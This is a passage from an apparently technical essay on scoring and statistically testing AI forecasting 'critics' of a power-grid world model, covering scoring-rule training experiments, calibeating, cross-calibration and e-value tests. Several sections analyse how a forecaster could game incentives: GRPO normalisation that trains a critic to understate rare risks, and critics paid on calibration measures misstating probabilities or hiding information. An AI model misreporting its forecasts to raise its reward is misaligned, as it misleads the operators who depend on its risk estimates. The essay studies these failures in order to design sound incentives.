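Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiment, in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, changing only the scoring rule used as the reward. The model answered yes-or-no questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire by a given date. It saw only summaries of articles published before the forecast date. The training set had 7,076 questions and the test set had 965, of which about 28% resolved "yes". Each copy trained for 200 steps with eight attempts per question, and gave five forecasts for every test question.

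In the results below, calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the share of events that happened, after sorting the forecasts into ten bands. AUC is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward in training | Brier (lower is better) | Log score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
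| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Beta(8, 8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |

Training improved on the original model's Brier score under every rule, and the improvement was significant at the 1% level for four rules and at the 5% level for Beta(8, 8). The order among the best few is much less certain. Turtel and colleagues trained most of the copies only once, and chance in a training run can easily produce a gap as small as the 0.0005 between the log and Brier copies. When they trained those two conditions three times each, the order reversed, with average Brier scores of 0.1651 for the log-trained copies and 0.1662 for the Brier-trained ones, and identical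 AUC. The ranking also depends on how the copies are tested. With only one forecast per question, the Beta(2, 8) copy had the best Brier score.

The two rewards differed somewhat more clearly in calibration. Over the three runs, the average calibration error was 0.043 for the log reward and 0.066 for the Brier reward, although the worst log run did worse than the best Brier run. Turtel and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that divides forecasting error into bias (probabilities too high or too low overall), noise (scatter unrelated to the outcome) and lack of information. By that estimate, the Brier-trained copies made more use of relevant information, while the log-trained ones had less bias and less noise. This pattern persisted across the repeated runs. If it holds elsewhere, a log-trained critic would suit an operator who acts on single forecasts, and Brier-trained critics would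 suit one who averages many forecasts.

Beta(8, 8) did worst of the five, and its calibration was barely better than the original model's. It puts almost all its weight around 50%, though most of the events were less likely than that. This was only one run, but the result is what we would expect if a critic learns least where the rule puts the least weight. For a safety critic, this is a reason to be wary of Beta(2, 8) as well.

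The experiment has a more serious limit for rare harms. Turtel and colleagues clipped all forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999 to keep the calculations stable, so a forecast of one in 10,000 received the same reward as one in 1,000. That hardly matters for news questions where more than a quarter of the answers are "yes", but it could matter a great deal for accidents. Lowering the clip is easy, but the critic would still need enough rare events to learn from. Turtel and colleagues also used one model and one group of settings for all five rules, and they warn against treating any rule as the winner.

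### When the training method undoes the rule

A developer can choose a proper scoring rule and still train a critic to misstate its probabilities. GRPO in its original form divides each score by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. Ye and colleagues show that, with large groups, the critic then learns to state probabilities proportional to each outcome's true probability divided by the standard deviation of scores when that outcome occurs.

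Suppose the true risk is 5% and the critic's answers cluster closely around 5%. Under any strictly proper rule for yes-or-no events, the scores then spread about 19 times as widely if an overload happens as if none does. Dividing by the spread turns odds of 1 to 19 into odds of 1 to 361, so training pushes the critic towards a forecast of about 0.3%. The distortion gets worse as its answers fall. The critic would learn to understate the risks it is meant to find, and a different scoring rule would not help. Leaving out the division, as both research teams did, fixes the problem.

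Ye and colleagues tested this on questions with several possible answers. Dividing by the standard deviation made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

In their main experiment, the model also searches for its own evidence. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events, having it search dated news articles and forecast each event at several dates before the outcome. On later events, its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, where lower is better. This score is for questions with several possible answers, so its scale differs from the one above. When they gave one model the evidence another had collected, they found that training had improved both the search and the use of evidence. This is encouraging for critics, because they may often beat a world model by finding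 evidence it never took in.

### How accurate are AI forecasters now?

The best AI forecasters have recently become about as accurate as the best human ones on ordinary questions about future events. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested twelve models on 464 questions from 2024, and even the strongest, OpenAI's o3, was significantly less accurate than a group of experts.

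Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, Metaculus reports, they scored −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest score as −0.26, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.935). The best people may still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in late August in the summer Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone.

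ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that owns the Superforecaster trademark, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with human forecasts that all date from 2024. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for the autumn. The Metaculus results do not have this weakness, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season.

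A more important criticism for paying critics is that forecasters who are given a probability may be unable to improve on it. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters receive a prediction market's current price, much as the grid critic receives the world model's probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared their scores with that price's score. By 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A learned model of a power grid may be easier to beat than a market price, which combines what many traders know. Still, a critic that matches the best human forecasters might earn nothing.

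Safety questions also differ from most tournament questions. "Will a line overload if we carry out this plan?" is a conditional question, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers Alexander spoke to in November thought the gap was gradually closing but that AI still trailed top superforecasters on these questions. Both people and AI are also weak at forecasting AI progress itself. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though that summer leading forecasters had given it a 5% chance of doing so that year.

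The institute is now testing conditional forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with a single change. The replays show them how often each outcome happens, so they can compare a forecast with something close to the true probability instead of with a single outcome. A grid operator could do the same with a simulator, but the comparison would be only as accurate as the simulator.

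## If the critic scores better, was the world model miscalibrated?

The world model wasn't necessarily miscalibrated. A critic can outscore it because the model's probabilities are too high or too low overall, or because the critic can tell risky plans from safe ones when the model gives them all the same probability. A model with the second weakness may still be perfectly calibrated. The operator needs to know which fault it is paying the critic to find. A record of past outcomes is enough to correct probabilities that are too low, but telling plans apart takes information that the model doesn't have.

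### How the Brier loss splits in two

The Brier loss is the Brier score without its minus sign, so lower is better. To split it, sort the events into groups by the forecast they received. Suppose a forecaster gave probability r to every event in a group, and a share a of those events happened. The average loss in the group is

a(1 − r)² + (1 − a)r² = (r − a)² + a(1 − a).

This is the same algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper, with the observed share in place of the forecaster's belief. Averaging over the groups, each weighted by its size, gives

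B = K + R.

K is the calibration error, the average squared gap between a forecast and the share of events that happened. (The training experiments described earlier used the unsquared gap.) R is the average of a(1 − a). It is small when nearly all or nearly none of the events in each group happened, so a lower R means better refinement. Changing a group's forecast changes K but not R.

*Calibeating* illustrates the difference with an example in which it rains only on odd days. A forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days separates the rainy days from the dry ones perfectly but gives the wrong probabilities, so R = 0 and K = 1/16. A forecaster who says 50% every day has K = 0 and R = 1/4. The miscalibrated forecaster therefore has the lower total loss, 1/16 against 1/4.

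The critic's average payment is the model's loss minus its own, which is

(K of model − K of critic) + (R of model − R of critic).

A positive total doesn't reveal which bracket it came from.

### Two grids with the same payment

Suppose that every switching plan on a grid, which we call the uniform grid, really carries a 5% risk of an overload. The world model forecasts 2% and the critic forecasts 5%. Both forecasters put all the plans in a single group, so R is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for both. The model's calibration error is (0.02 − 0.05)² = 0.0009 and the critic's is zero. The critic's expected gain is 0.0009 points per plan, all of it from the model's miscalibration.

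On a different, mixed grid, a tenth of the plans carry an 11% risk and the rest carry 1%. The average risk is 2%, which matches the model's forecast for every plan, so the model is perfectly calibrated. The critic can tell which plans are which, perhaps because the risky ones all involve an ageing substation. The model's R is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and the critic's is 0.1 × 0.11 × 0.89 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0187. The critic's expected gain is again 0.0009 points per plan, or £9 at £10,000 per point, but this time none of it comes from miscalibration.

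The next table adds two more cases. In one, the model has both faults. In the other, the critic correctly identifies which plans are risky but overstates how much riskier they are than the others.

| True risks, and what the critic says | Model's K | Critic's gain in R | Critic's K | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5%; critic says 5% | 0.0009 | 0 | 0 | 0.0009 |
| A tenth 11%, the rest 1%; critic says so | 0 | 0.0009 | 0 | 0.0009 |
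| A tenth 14%, the rest 4%; critic says so | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0 | 0.0018 |
| A tenth 11%, the rest 1%; critic says 20% and 0% | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0 |

The critic in the last row has valuable information but earns nothing because it attaches bad probabilities to it. An operator who dismissed this critic for earning nothing would miss that information.

The model on the mixed grid is calibrated even though its 2% forecast is wrong for every plan, including those that carry an 11% risk. Calibration is a property of the whole set of forecasts, and the errors cancel. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) explains what calibration guarantees. If someone chooses the best action for each forecast, the calibration error, measured by the scoring rule that matches their decision, equals their regret. Regret is how much better they could have done by choosing a different action for each forecast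 value. An operator with a 3% limit who sees only the calibrated 2% is therefore right to approve every plan on the mixed grid. With the critic's information, the operator would do better to block the 100 riskiest plans in every 1,000. This would prevent 11 of the 20 overloads but also stop 89 harmless plans.

Although the payments are equal, the critic's forecasts are worth more on the uniform grid than on the mixed one. The 3% limit implies that allowing one harmful plan is as bad as blocking about 32 harmless ones. At that ratio, acting on the critic's forecasts avoids losses equivalent to blocking about 260 harmless plans per thousand on the mixed grid and about 650 on the uniform one, where the operator should block everything.

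### Do other scoring rules agree?

Foster and Hart show that the same split holds for every proper scoring rule, though the measure of distance in each part changes with the rule. Under the log score, K becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the observed shares from the forecasts, and R becomes the average entropy within the groups. The critic's expected payment is then no longer the same on both grids. It is 0.0163 points per plan on the uniform grid and 0.0130 on the mixed one.

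If a forecaster's calibration error tends to zero under the Brier score, it does so under every bounded proper scoring rule. But which of two forecasters has better refinement can depend on the rule. Foster and Hart give an example of two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one with better refinement under the Brier score and the other with better refinement under the spherical score.

The Brier and log scores can disagree in the same way. Suppose critic A picks out the 11% plans on the mixed grid, while critic B can tell which half of the plans carry no risk and knows that the other half average 4%. Both are calibrated. A earns more under the Brier score (0.0009 against 0.0004), but B earns slightly more under the log score (0.0141 against 0.0130), which gives a large reward for ruling out an overload. When one forecaster's groups subdivide another's, its refinement is at least as good under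 every proper rule. Both critics subdivide the model's single group, so neither critic's advantage over the model depends on the choice of rule.

### Relabelling the world model's forecasts

Once the outcomes are known, the operator can relabel the model's forecasts to find out whether it paid the critic for exposing poor calibration or poor sorting. It replaces each forecast p with p*, the share of events given that forecast that actually happened. A 2% forecast becomes 5% on the uniform grid but stays at 2% on the mixed grid. Relabelling removes the calibration error without changing how the model sorts events into groups, and *Calibeating* shows that no other relabelling of those groups gives a lower loss.

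The critic's payment, averaged over all events, then splits into

[S(p*, y) − S(p, y)] + [S(q, y) − S(p*, y)].

The first bracket is the model's calibration error, which anyone with the record of outcomes could have corrected. The second is what the critic adds to a corrected model. It is zero on the uniform grid and 0.0009 on the mixed one. If the operator also relabels the critic's forecasts, it can recognise the critic who said 20% and 0%, whose payment then rises from zero to 0.0009.

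This works well only if each group contains many events. If the model never gives the same forecast twice, every group holds one event, and relabelling replaces each forecast with the outcome. R is then zero, and the whole loss looks like miscalibration. The distortion can still be serious with larger groups. Suppose a calibrated model spreads a thousand plans over fifty slightly different forecasts near 2%, with twenty plans in each group. Chance alone produces an average calibration error of about 0.0196/20, or 0.00098, which is more than the real error on the uniform grid. With all thousand plans in one group, the error from chance would be about 0.00002.

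The operator should therefore merge neighbouring forecasts into wider groups and choose those groups before it sees the outcomes. This makes the split approximate. For rules that change smoothly with the forecast, Foster and Hart prove that the discrepancy is at most proportional to the width of the groups.

### Calibeating: what a running tally can earn

Relabelling after the fact uses outcomes that nobody knew when the forecasts were due. *Calibeating* shows that a forecaster can get the same benefit using only past outcomes. Whenever the model forecasts 2%, the forecaster reports the share of the model's earlier 2% forecasts that were followed by an overload. It does the same for every other forecast value. In the long run its loss is no greater than the model's R, so it beats the model by at least the model's calibration error.

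The forecaster needs no knowledge of power grids to do this. It uses the model's numbers only to sort the events, so the method would work just as well if the model labelled its plans red, green and blue. The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chose, as long as the number of distinct forecasts grows more slowly than the number of events. It doesn't require the events to be independent or the risks to stay constant.

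The proof rests on the fact that a running average is nearly as good as the final one. After t events, with N distinct forecast values, the tally's average loss exceeds the model's R by at most

(N/t)(ln(t/N) + 1).

For one forecast value and a thousand plans, this limit is 0.0079, almost nine times the calibration error on the uniform grid. It falls to 0.0009 only after about 11,500 plans, and a model with twenty forecast values would need twenty times as many. In *Calibeating Made Simple*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that no method can offer a guarantee that shrinks faster. They prove this by showing that calibeating is equivalent to the standard online learning problem of doing nearly as well as the best fixed forecast within each group.

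Those limits cover the worst case, and a critic can expect to do better when plans are independent. Suppose a critic on the uniform grid copies the model's 2% for the first plan and then follows the tally, with each plan resolving before the next forecast is due. Its expected losses exceed its gains for about the first 340 plans, while the tally is still erratic. After a thousand plans, its expected net gain is about £5,400, compared with £9,000 for a critic that knew the 5% from the start. On the mixed grid, the same critic has an expected loss of about £1,500, because there is no calibration error to exploit and its early forecasts are noisy.

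The operator could keep its own tally and score critics against it, which may seem fairer than paying them for one, but it seems better to go on scoring against the model's forecast, p. Scoring against the tally works well on the uniform grid, where a critic that knows the true 5% would earn about £3,600 over the first thousand plans for supplying early a figure that the tally approaches slowly. On the mixed grid, however, the tally is worse than the model, so a critic could earn £1,500 just by repeating the model's forecasts. Scoring against p prevents this, because a copy always earns zero. The operator can use the tally for bookkeeping until the record clearly favours the relabelled forecasts, and then install them as the new world model.

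Under the log score, the tally's forecast must never be 0%, but without an adjustment it would be 0% until the first overload. The long version of *Calibeating* avoids this by starting each group with one fictitious event, counted as half a yes and half a no. After twenty plans without an overload, the forecast is 0.5/21, or about 2.4%.

### Cross-calibration: testing each forecaster given the other's forecasts

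A stricter calibration test, which groups events by both forecasts at once, can catch a model like the one on the mixed grid. Feinberg and Stewart call this cross-calibration in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008). They divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, and in each period every forecaster names the interval it believes contains the event's probability. A forecaster passes if, for every combination of forecasts that keeps recurring, the long-run share of events that happen lies in the interval that forecaster named.

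Suppose one economist repeatedly puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% while another puts it at 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of the periods when they disagree this way, so at least one of them fails a calibration test on those periods. Both could pass if they were tested separately.

On the uniform grid, where the model forecasts 2% and the critic 5%, 5% of plans lead to overloads, so the model fails and the critic passes. On the mixed grid, the model forecasts 2% for every plan, while the critic forecasts 11% for some and 1% for others. The overload shares in those two groups are 11% and 1%, so the model fails again, although it is calibrated when judged alone. An operator can therefore tell the two faults apart by running both tests. If the model fails the ordinary test, its numbers need correcting, and if it fails only the stricter one, it lacks information.

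Both forecasters can also fail, as critics A and B do when the operator tests them against each other. The overloads per thousand plans could be distributed like this:

| Plans | Critic A says | Critic B says | Share with an overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 4% | 11% |
| 400 | 1% | 4% | 2.25% |
| 500 | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Critic A forecasts 1% both for plans with a 2.25% risk and for plans with no risk. Critic B forecasts 4% both for plans with an 11% risk and for plans with a 2.25% risk. Each has information the other lacks, and the last column is a better forecast than either. It would earn 0.0010 Brier points per plan against the model, compared with A's 0.0009 and B's 0.0004. *Calibeating* shows that tallying past outcomes for each combination of forecasts eventually produces such a column, and so eventually does at least as well as the relabelled forecasts of every forecaster included.

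Feinberg and Stewart prove that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes their test with probability one, whatever the others do. If such a forecaster takes part, a false expert fails for all but a topologically small set of possible truths. Two forecasters can both pass only if their forecasts eventually stay in the same or neighbouring intervals, so the false expert would have to end up close to the truth. This is an advantage over testing forecasters one at a time, since a forecaster that knows nothing can pass an ordinary calibration test. But it depends on a true expert taking part, and a grid operator can't assume that its critic is one.

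The test also needs a great deal of data. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, simulated it with two forecasters and five intervals, which gives 25 combinations. One forecaster knew the true probabilities and should have passed. With 10,000 events, it passed in only 11% of the simulations, because some combinations were so rare that chance pushed their shares outside the right interval. Its pass rate reached 85% only with a million events. Five intervals would also be far too coarse for the grid, since 2% and 5% both fall in the lowest one. Intervals one percentage point wide would give 10,000 combinations.

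As an alternative to treating every combination of forecasts separately, Strähl and Ziegel propose regression tests, which in essence check whether the other forecasters' numbers help to predict the first forecaster's errors. In one simulation with 50 observations, the tests detected a forecaster who knew only the long-run distribution in more than 99% of runs. In a harder example with 200 observations, they detected the less informed forecaster only about half the time. The operator should expect to need more observations than this, because the simulated outcomes were continuous quantities, each of which carries more information than a yes or no about a rare overload.

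For yes-or-no events, Strähl and Ziegel show that passing means that, given everybody's forecasts, the probability of the event is the number this forecaster stated. Foster and Hart call doing this against a reference forecaster "complete calibeating", and prove that a decision maker can then ignore the reference without loss, whatever their goals. If a critic does this against the world model, the model's forecast adds nothing to the critic's, which is a strong reason to rebuild the model around the critic's information.

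### Why not pay for calibration directly?

An operator that mainly wants to know whether its model is miscalibrated might pay the critic for having the smaller calibration error, but this would reward the critic for withholding information. For example, the critic on the mixed grid can sort a thousand plans into 100 with an 11% risk and 900 with a 1% risk. If it reports these correct probabilities, chance still produces an average measured calibration error of about 0.000108. If it instead forecasts 2% for every plan, the average is about 0.000019, nearly six times smaller, because merging the groups lets their chance deviations offset one another.

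Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that this flaw is general. Under the standard measures they examine, replacing all forecasts with their average never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes. In their most extreme example, the true probabilities are spread between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster that states each probability exactly has a measured error of at least 1/3, because no two forecasts are the same, while one that always says 50% has an error close to zero.

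Events that resolve one at a time allow a subtler trick. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes events in blocks of three: a fair coin flip, an event that certainly won't happen and one that certainly will. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. By chance, its 50% forecasts will usually come true a little more or less than half the time. A strategic forecaster can correct this. If the coin comes up "yes", it says 50% for the event it knows won't happen, and if the coin comes up "no", it says 50% for the event it knows will. Its 50% forecasts then come true exactly half the time, and its calibration error is zero. A grid critic paid for low calibration error could likewise misstate the risk of a plan it understands perfectly in order to improve its score.

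Researchers call a calibration measure truthful if stating the real probabilities gives the lowest expected error. They also want it to be complete, meaning a calibrated forecaster's error approaches zero as events accumulate, and sound, meaning a miscalibrated forecaster's error does not. The Brier loss is truthful and sound but not complete, because even a perfect forecaster has the loss R.

Haghtalab and colleagues get close to all three by measuring the error on random subsets of the events. A forecaster doesn't know which of its past deviations will count, so it gains much less by offsetting them. Honest forecasts are then within a constant factor of the best achievable error. But *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) finds that a measure designed to protect people who act on forecasts also rewards forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty, which subsampling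 alone can't prevent.

Hartline and colleagues achieve exact truthfulness for forecasts that are all due before any outcome is known. Their measure chooses a random cutoff and divides the forecasts into those below it and those above. On each side, it adds up the differences between forecast and outcome and squares the sum. It adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of events, and averages over all cutoffs. Importantly, it never divides by the size of a group. If the outcomes are independent, the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances, so chance contributes the same total however the forecaster sorts the events, and merging groups no longer helps.

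On the mixed grid, with exactly 100 risky plans in the thousand, the honest critic and one that always says 2% now have the same expected error. If the number of risky plans also varies at random, the constant forecast does about 5% worse. The measure therefore removes the reward for hiding information but gives the critic little reason to gather any. It also assumes that outcomes are independent, but a single storm can overload many lines at once.

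*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when forecasts and outcomes alternate, no calibration measure can be exactly truthful, complete and sound, even for independent events. Under any complete and sound measure, some run of outcomes makes an honest record look so bad that a false forecast would improve it. Such runs can be extremely rare, though. Gokul and colleagues modify an existing measure by subtracting an allowance for errors of the size that chance produces and adding a small multiple of the Brier loss. The proportional advantage of misreporting then shrinks almost exponentially as the number of events grows.

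The score difference remains the better choice for paying critics because it is exactly truthful for each event and rewards both calibration and refinement. Calibration measures are still useful for diagnosing the world model. The incentive problem arises only when a forecaster chooses its forecasts to improve its result on the measure, and a locked model that earns nothing from the result has no incentive to do so. But if its developers train it to reduce the same measure, it could learn to give every plan the average risk.

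## How many outcomes does it take to rule out luck?

In the grid example, a critic that correctly forecasts 5% when the world model forecasts 2% needs about 184 switching plans before it can expect the evidence in its favour to reach 20 to 1. The operator doesn't have to wait that long to pay it and can settle payments after every event. If the model's 2% is right, the critic loses money on average, so an occasional undeserved £579 does little harm. Revising the world model is a bigger step because it affects every later plan. If the operator wrongly adopted the 5%, its 3% limit would block all of them. It should therefore test whether the critic was merely lucky before it revises the model.

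Suppose 2% is right for every plan. The chance that the critic is in profit under the Brier score after 200 plans is about 5%, because that takes eight or more overloads. But the critic is much more likely to be in profit at some point before then. A single overload in the first 28 plans puts it ahead at that moment, and the chance of at least one is 43%. If the critic may leave when it likes, or an auditor may choose when to report, the critic's record can easily end in profit.

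### The classical test of equal accuracy

Diebold and Mariano introduced the standard test for comparing two forecasters in 1995. It divides the average score difference d̄ over T events by an estimate of its standard error:

DM = √T × d̄ / ŝ.

Here ŝ measures how much the score differences vary, adjusted for correlation between nearby events. If the two forecasters are equally accurate and T is large, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 1.64 about 5% of the time.

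With ten overloads in 200 plans, the average Brier difference is 0.0009 and ŝ is about 0.013 if the outcomes are independent. DM is then 0.97, which is not significant, even though the overload rate matches the critic's forecast of 5%.

The test assumes that the score differences keep the same average and correlation pattern throughout, and it needs enough overloads for the normal approximation to hold. Even if the critic is right, the first 50 plans have an 8% chance of passing without an overload. Every payment is then −0.0021, so ŝ is zero and the test counts this as overwhelming evidence for the world model. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) proves that the test fails in a similar way for forecasts of extreme values, a problem that gets worse as the probabilities get smaller.

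The 5% error rate holds only if the operator fixes T in advance and tests once. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally accurate forecasters over 600 events and compared them with a t-test, which is close to the Diebold-Mariano test when outcomes don't overlap. When the evaluator could also stop at 150, 300 or 450 events if the result was significant, the false positive rate rose from 5% to 12%. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, ran the Diebold-Mariano test after every event, again with equally accurate forecasters. The chance of at least one false positive passed 5% after roughly 100 events and kept rising.

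The operator could commit to 200 plans and ignore the results until all of them are in, but waiting would be reckless if many overloads occurred in the first month.

### Evidence as winnings from a bet

An e-value is a measure of evidence that stays valid no matter when the operator stops collecting outcomes. Suppose the critic starts with £1 of play money and bets everything it has on each plan in turn, at odds that are fair if the world model is right. On the first plan, it puts 5% of its money on an overload and 95% on no overload. If the world model's probability of an overload is 2%, fair odds return 50 times the stake, so an overload turns the £1 into £2.50. If there is no overload, the critic is left with 0.95/0.98, or about 97p.

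After n plans with k overloads, the critic's capital is

(0.05/0.02)ᵏ × (0.95/0.98)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the outcomes were under the critic's forecasts than under the model's. Ten overloads in 200 plans give a ratio of about 26. Four overloads, the number the model predicts, give about 0.09, or 11 to 1 in the model's favour.

If the model is right, each bet is fair, since 0.02 × 2.50 + 0.98 × 0.97 = 1 (before rounding). The critic's expected capital therefore stays at £1 whatever rule it uses for stopping. Suppose it plans to stop as soon as it has £20. If it had more than a 1 in 20 chance of getting there, its expected capital would exceed £1, which is impossible in a fair game. So the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the operator checks it. This result is called Ville's inequality. An e-value against a hypothesis is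 any non-negative quantity whose expected value under that hypothesis is at most one.

Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections*, applies this to a setting very like the critic's, in which someone proposes a correction to an existing model before seeing the outcomes. The logarithm of the ratio is exactly the correction's total advantage in log score. An operator that pays critics by the log score can therefore read the test result from its total payments, with 3.0 points corresponding to a ratio of 20. The guarantee also holds if someone chooses the cases as the record develops, so a critic may pick which plans to challenge, provided it does so before they resolve.

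If the true risk is 5%, the critic gains 0.0163 log points per plan on average, and 3.0/0.0163 gives the 184 plans mentioned above. If the true risk is 2%, the ratio should fall to 1/20 after about 247 plans, which would be equally strong evidence against the critic's forecast.

### What it costs to be allowed to stop

Those are averages, and a correct critic can easily take longer. The table compares the running ratio with a conventional test that counts overloads once, after 200 plans.

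| Rule for rejecting the model's 2% | Chance if 2% is true | Chance if 5% is true |
|---|---|---|
| At least 8 overloads in exactly 200 plans | 4.9% | 79% |
| Ratio reaches 20 at any time within 200 plans | 2.3% | 63% |

The ratio gives fewer false alarms but also misses more correct critics. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) reports that tests of this kind often need nearly twice as much data to match a conventional test. In one of its experiments, the conventional test detected a real effect 90% of the time, a standard e-value method 44%, and a test that predicts the conventional test's final result 91%.

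*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) proves that any valid test with a planned number of observations has a version that permits early stopping and gives the same answer at the planned end. Under the counting rule in the table, for example, if the eighth overload comes on plan 120, the operator can stop at once, because the next 80 plans can't change the result. Such a test suits an operator that knows how many plans it will assess. The likelihood ratio seems better suited to a world model that stays in use indefinitely, since it needs no end date.

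### Is the model wrong, or is the critic closer?

The same ten overloads in 200 plans gave a likelihood ratio of 26 but an insignificant Diebold-Mariano (DM) statistic of 0.97, mainly because the two tests check different things. The likelihood ratio tests whether the risk is 2%, at which we would expect four overloads. The DM test checks whether the critic's Brier score is better on average, which is true only if the risk is above 3.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. At 3.5% we would expect seven overloads, and ten is not far above seven.

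A high ratio therefore shows that the model's forecast is wrong, but not that the critic's is closer. If the true risk is 3%, the model is off by one percentage point and the critic by two. In that case the ratio tends to fall in the long run, but it has a roughly even chance of reaching 20 first. Choi stresses that reaching 20 doesn't identify the cause either. On the mixed grid, the model's 2% was perfectly calibrated, but the critic could pick out the 11% plans. The critic can expect to reach 20 there after about 231 plans, nearly as soon as on the uniform grid.

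The probability that the critic is right depends on the operator's initial beliefs as well as the ratio of 26. If the operator initially thought the model was 20 times as likely to be right as the critic, it should now consider the two about equally likely.

Henzi and Ziegel construct an e-value for the score difference. It tests the hypothesis that, at every event, the model's expected score is at least as good as the critic's, given what was known when the forecasts were made. For the grid critic under the Brier score, this means that the risk never exceeds 3.5%. The critic stakes a share λ of its capital on each plan. It loses the stake if there is no overload and wins 27.6 times the stake if there is one, the same ratio as the real payments of £21 and £579. If the true risk is 5%, staking about 1.6% gives the fastest average growth. Ten overloads in 200 plans then give an e-value of only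 1.8.

The method works for any proper scoring rule and requires no assumptions about how outcomes arise. If the hypothesis is instead that the model is at least as good as the rival under every proper scoring rule, the fastest-growing e-value is again the likelihood ratio.

### Better sometimes or better on average?

Rejecting Henzi and Ziegel's hypothesis shows only that the critic was better at some point. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a forecaster that is slightly better than its rival on Sundays and much worse on every other day. With enough data, a test will reject the hypothesis that this forecaster is never better, although nobody should prefer it overall.

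They therefore test whether one forecaster has been better on average so far. They also give a confidence sequence, which is a confidence interval recalculated after every event so that, with 95% probability, every interval contains the true average score difference up to that event. Their main method assumes only that the score differences stay within known limits. The average may drift, and the outcomes may depend on one another or on the forecasts. The log score has no such limits, so it needs a modified version of the method.

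The stronger conclusions take more data. The table assumes that 5% is true and that each test uses the best settings for that case.

| What the operator wants to show | Test | Plans for expected evidence of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is not 2% | Likelihood ratio | 184 |
| The critic's Brier score was better at some point | Henzi and Ziegel | about 1,000 |
| The critic's Brier score was better on average | Choe and Ramdas | about 1,800 |

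The last figure depends on the fact that no payment here can exceed 0.0579. If the operator assumes only that Brier differences lie between −1 and 1, the figure rises to about 8,700.

Both teams compared statistical methods that turn the output of weather models into probabilities, using next-day rain forecasts for four European airports. For one pair of methods at Frankfurt, Henzi and Ziegel's e-value was about 160 billion, while Choe and Ramdas's was 1.3. The data almost rule out the possibility that the weaker method was always at least as good as the other, but by Choe and Ramdas's measure they give very little evidence about which was better on average. At Brussels, both e-values for the same pair were above 100.

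Choe and Ramdas also compared forecasts for 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. Probabilities derived from Las Vegas betting odds beat those of the statistics website FiveThirtyEight, with an e-value of 2,979. The average advantage in Brier score was between 0.0006 and 0.0027 per game, a range that includes the grid critic's expected 0.0009. The confidence sequence favoured the betting odds only after roughly 10,000 games.

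For the grid operator, a likelihood ratio above 20 seems enough reason to investigate the model, and perhaps to suspend those plans. To replace the model's forecasts with the critic's, the operator would need evidence that the critic's forecasts are better on average. That evidence would be about past forecasts and, as Choe and Ramdas point out, would apply to future events only if the operator assumes that conditions will stay similar.

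### When the model's error changes direction

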